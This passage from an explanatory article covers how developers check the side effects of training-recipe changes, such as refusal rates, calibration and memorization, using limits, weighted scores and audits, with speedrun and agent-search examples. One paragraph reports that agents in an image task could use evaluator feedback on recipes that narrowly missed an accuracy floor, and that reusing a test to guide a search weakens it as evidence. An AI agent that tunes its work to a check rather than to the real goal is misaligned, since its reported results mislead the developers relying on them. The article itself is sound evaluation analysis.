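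A test on a small model can also give the wrong answer because a side effect can reverse with model size or training length, as Muon's advantage over AdamW after fine-tuning did in Li and colleagues' experiments. König and colleagues point out that small models alone can't establish whether a result will hold at larger scale. Checking that requires at least a few larger runs.

Testing a substitute that takes less compute than the actual change can also give misleading results. Researchers often study privacy by fine-tuning a finished model on the same text several times, instead of including the text once in pretraining. König and colleagues say this overestimates how much a model leaks, because models forget much of what they see early in a long run. A developer who relied on this method might needlessly reject a useful change.

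### Limits, weighted scores and audits

After measuring a side effect, a developer has to decide how to act on the result. One option is a hard limit, such as rejecting any recipe whose model refuses less than 93 percent of harmful requests. Hard limits are easy to understand, but measurement noise can make them reject harmless changes. With 20 limits, each with an independent 5 percent chance of rejecting a harmless change, 64 percent of harmless changes would fail at least one.

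A limit also has to refer to a fixed standard. If the developer compares each recipe only with the one before it, and the test can't detect a drop of half a point, 50 accepted changes could lower the refusal rate by 25 points undetected.

A weighted score takes a property into account without automatically rejecting a change that harms it. If the score is the loss plus half the calibration error, a rise of 0.02 in calibration error cancels a 0.01-nat reduction in loss. Someone has to choose that weight, and a large enough reduction in loss can still outweigh serious harm. A weighted score also requires the most measurements of any option because every candidate needs one, which means 1,000 measurements in the earlier example of 50 rounds with 20 candidates each.

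Checking a limit only on the winner of each round would take 50 measurements, plus some for replacements when a winner fails. An audit after every tenth accepted change would take five. If an audit reveals a problem, the developer can find the change that introduced it in three or four tests, by testing the recipe as it stood after the fifth of those ten changes and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. But developers may build on a bad change for months before they notice it.

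A limit on a property becomes a target, so recipes tend to end up close to it, as with the speedrun's loss requirement. djdumpling, a student who worked on an entry with two classmates in May 2026, says that a small change to the model's attention layers first lowered the average loss to about 3.275. That left room to cut 30 training steps, after which the loss was 3.2787, just under the permitted 3.28. Ten runs gave the students good statistical evidence that the entry met the target. This is how the loss rule is meant to work, but with a limit on refusals, the same process would use up any safety margin to gain speed.

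Agents respond to limits too. In Ning and colleagues' image task, the evaluator reported the accuracy of fast recipes that narrowly missed the 96 percent floor, and the agents could use that feedback in their next attempts. A test also stops being independent evidence when it is used repeatedly to guide a search. *AutoScientists* (2026), on teams of agents improving a small language model, acknowledges this about its own validation loss. Developers can protect an audit by using prompts that no part of the search has seen and replacing them from time to time.

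### What developers check now

The Allen Institute for AI checks more than loss when it compares training recipes for its OLMo models. The 30 development tasks that Heineman and colleagues analysed, many of them from the OLMo 2 evaluation, cover knowledge, mathematics and programming. Tasks like these could reveal that a recipe made a model better at general text but worse at code, though they would not reveal a change in calibration, memorization or retention of safety tuning.

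Developers sometimes repeat training runs, but mostly with small models. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages, compared its corpus with a rival's by training 400-million-parameter models with five seeds on each, and the worst run on its own corpus beat the best run on the rival's. The researchers did each larger run only once because of the cost, and they describe this as common practice.

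No published audit appears to have checked speedrun records, or recipes found by AI agents, for calibration, robustness, memorization or safety. METR (2026) classified the ideas in the speedrun's records and their speedups, but not the behaviour of the models. *Progress over Points* (2025) turns the speedrun into a test for AI agents and mainly measures loss and training time. *AutoData* (2026) comes closest to an audit. Its agents used a small GPT-2 model to search for ways to select training text, and the methods they found also worked on several larger models and on other evaluation measures. This is some evidence that the methods didn't merely exploit the score used in the search.

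A first audit of the speedrun could compare the original 45-minute recipe with the 81-second one from May 2026. Ten runs of each would take less than eight hours on one machine with eight H100 processors. The code is public, and the models already have roughly the same loss because contestants aim for 3.28. The models are too weak for a meaningful test of refusals, but researchers could compare their calibration, memorization, handling of misspelled text and how much they forget in fine-tuning. If any of these differed, researchers could remove changes one at a time, which would help to show which records were responsible.
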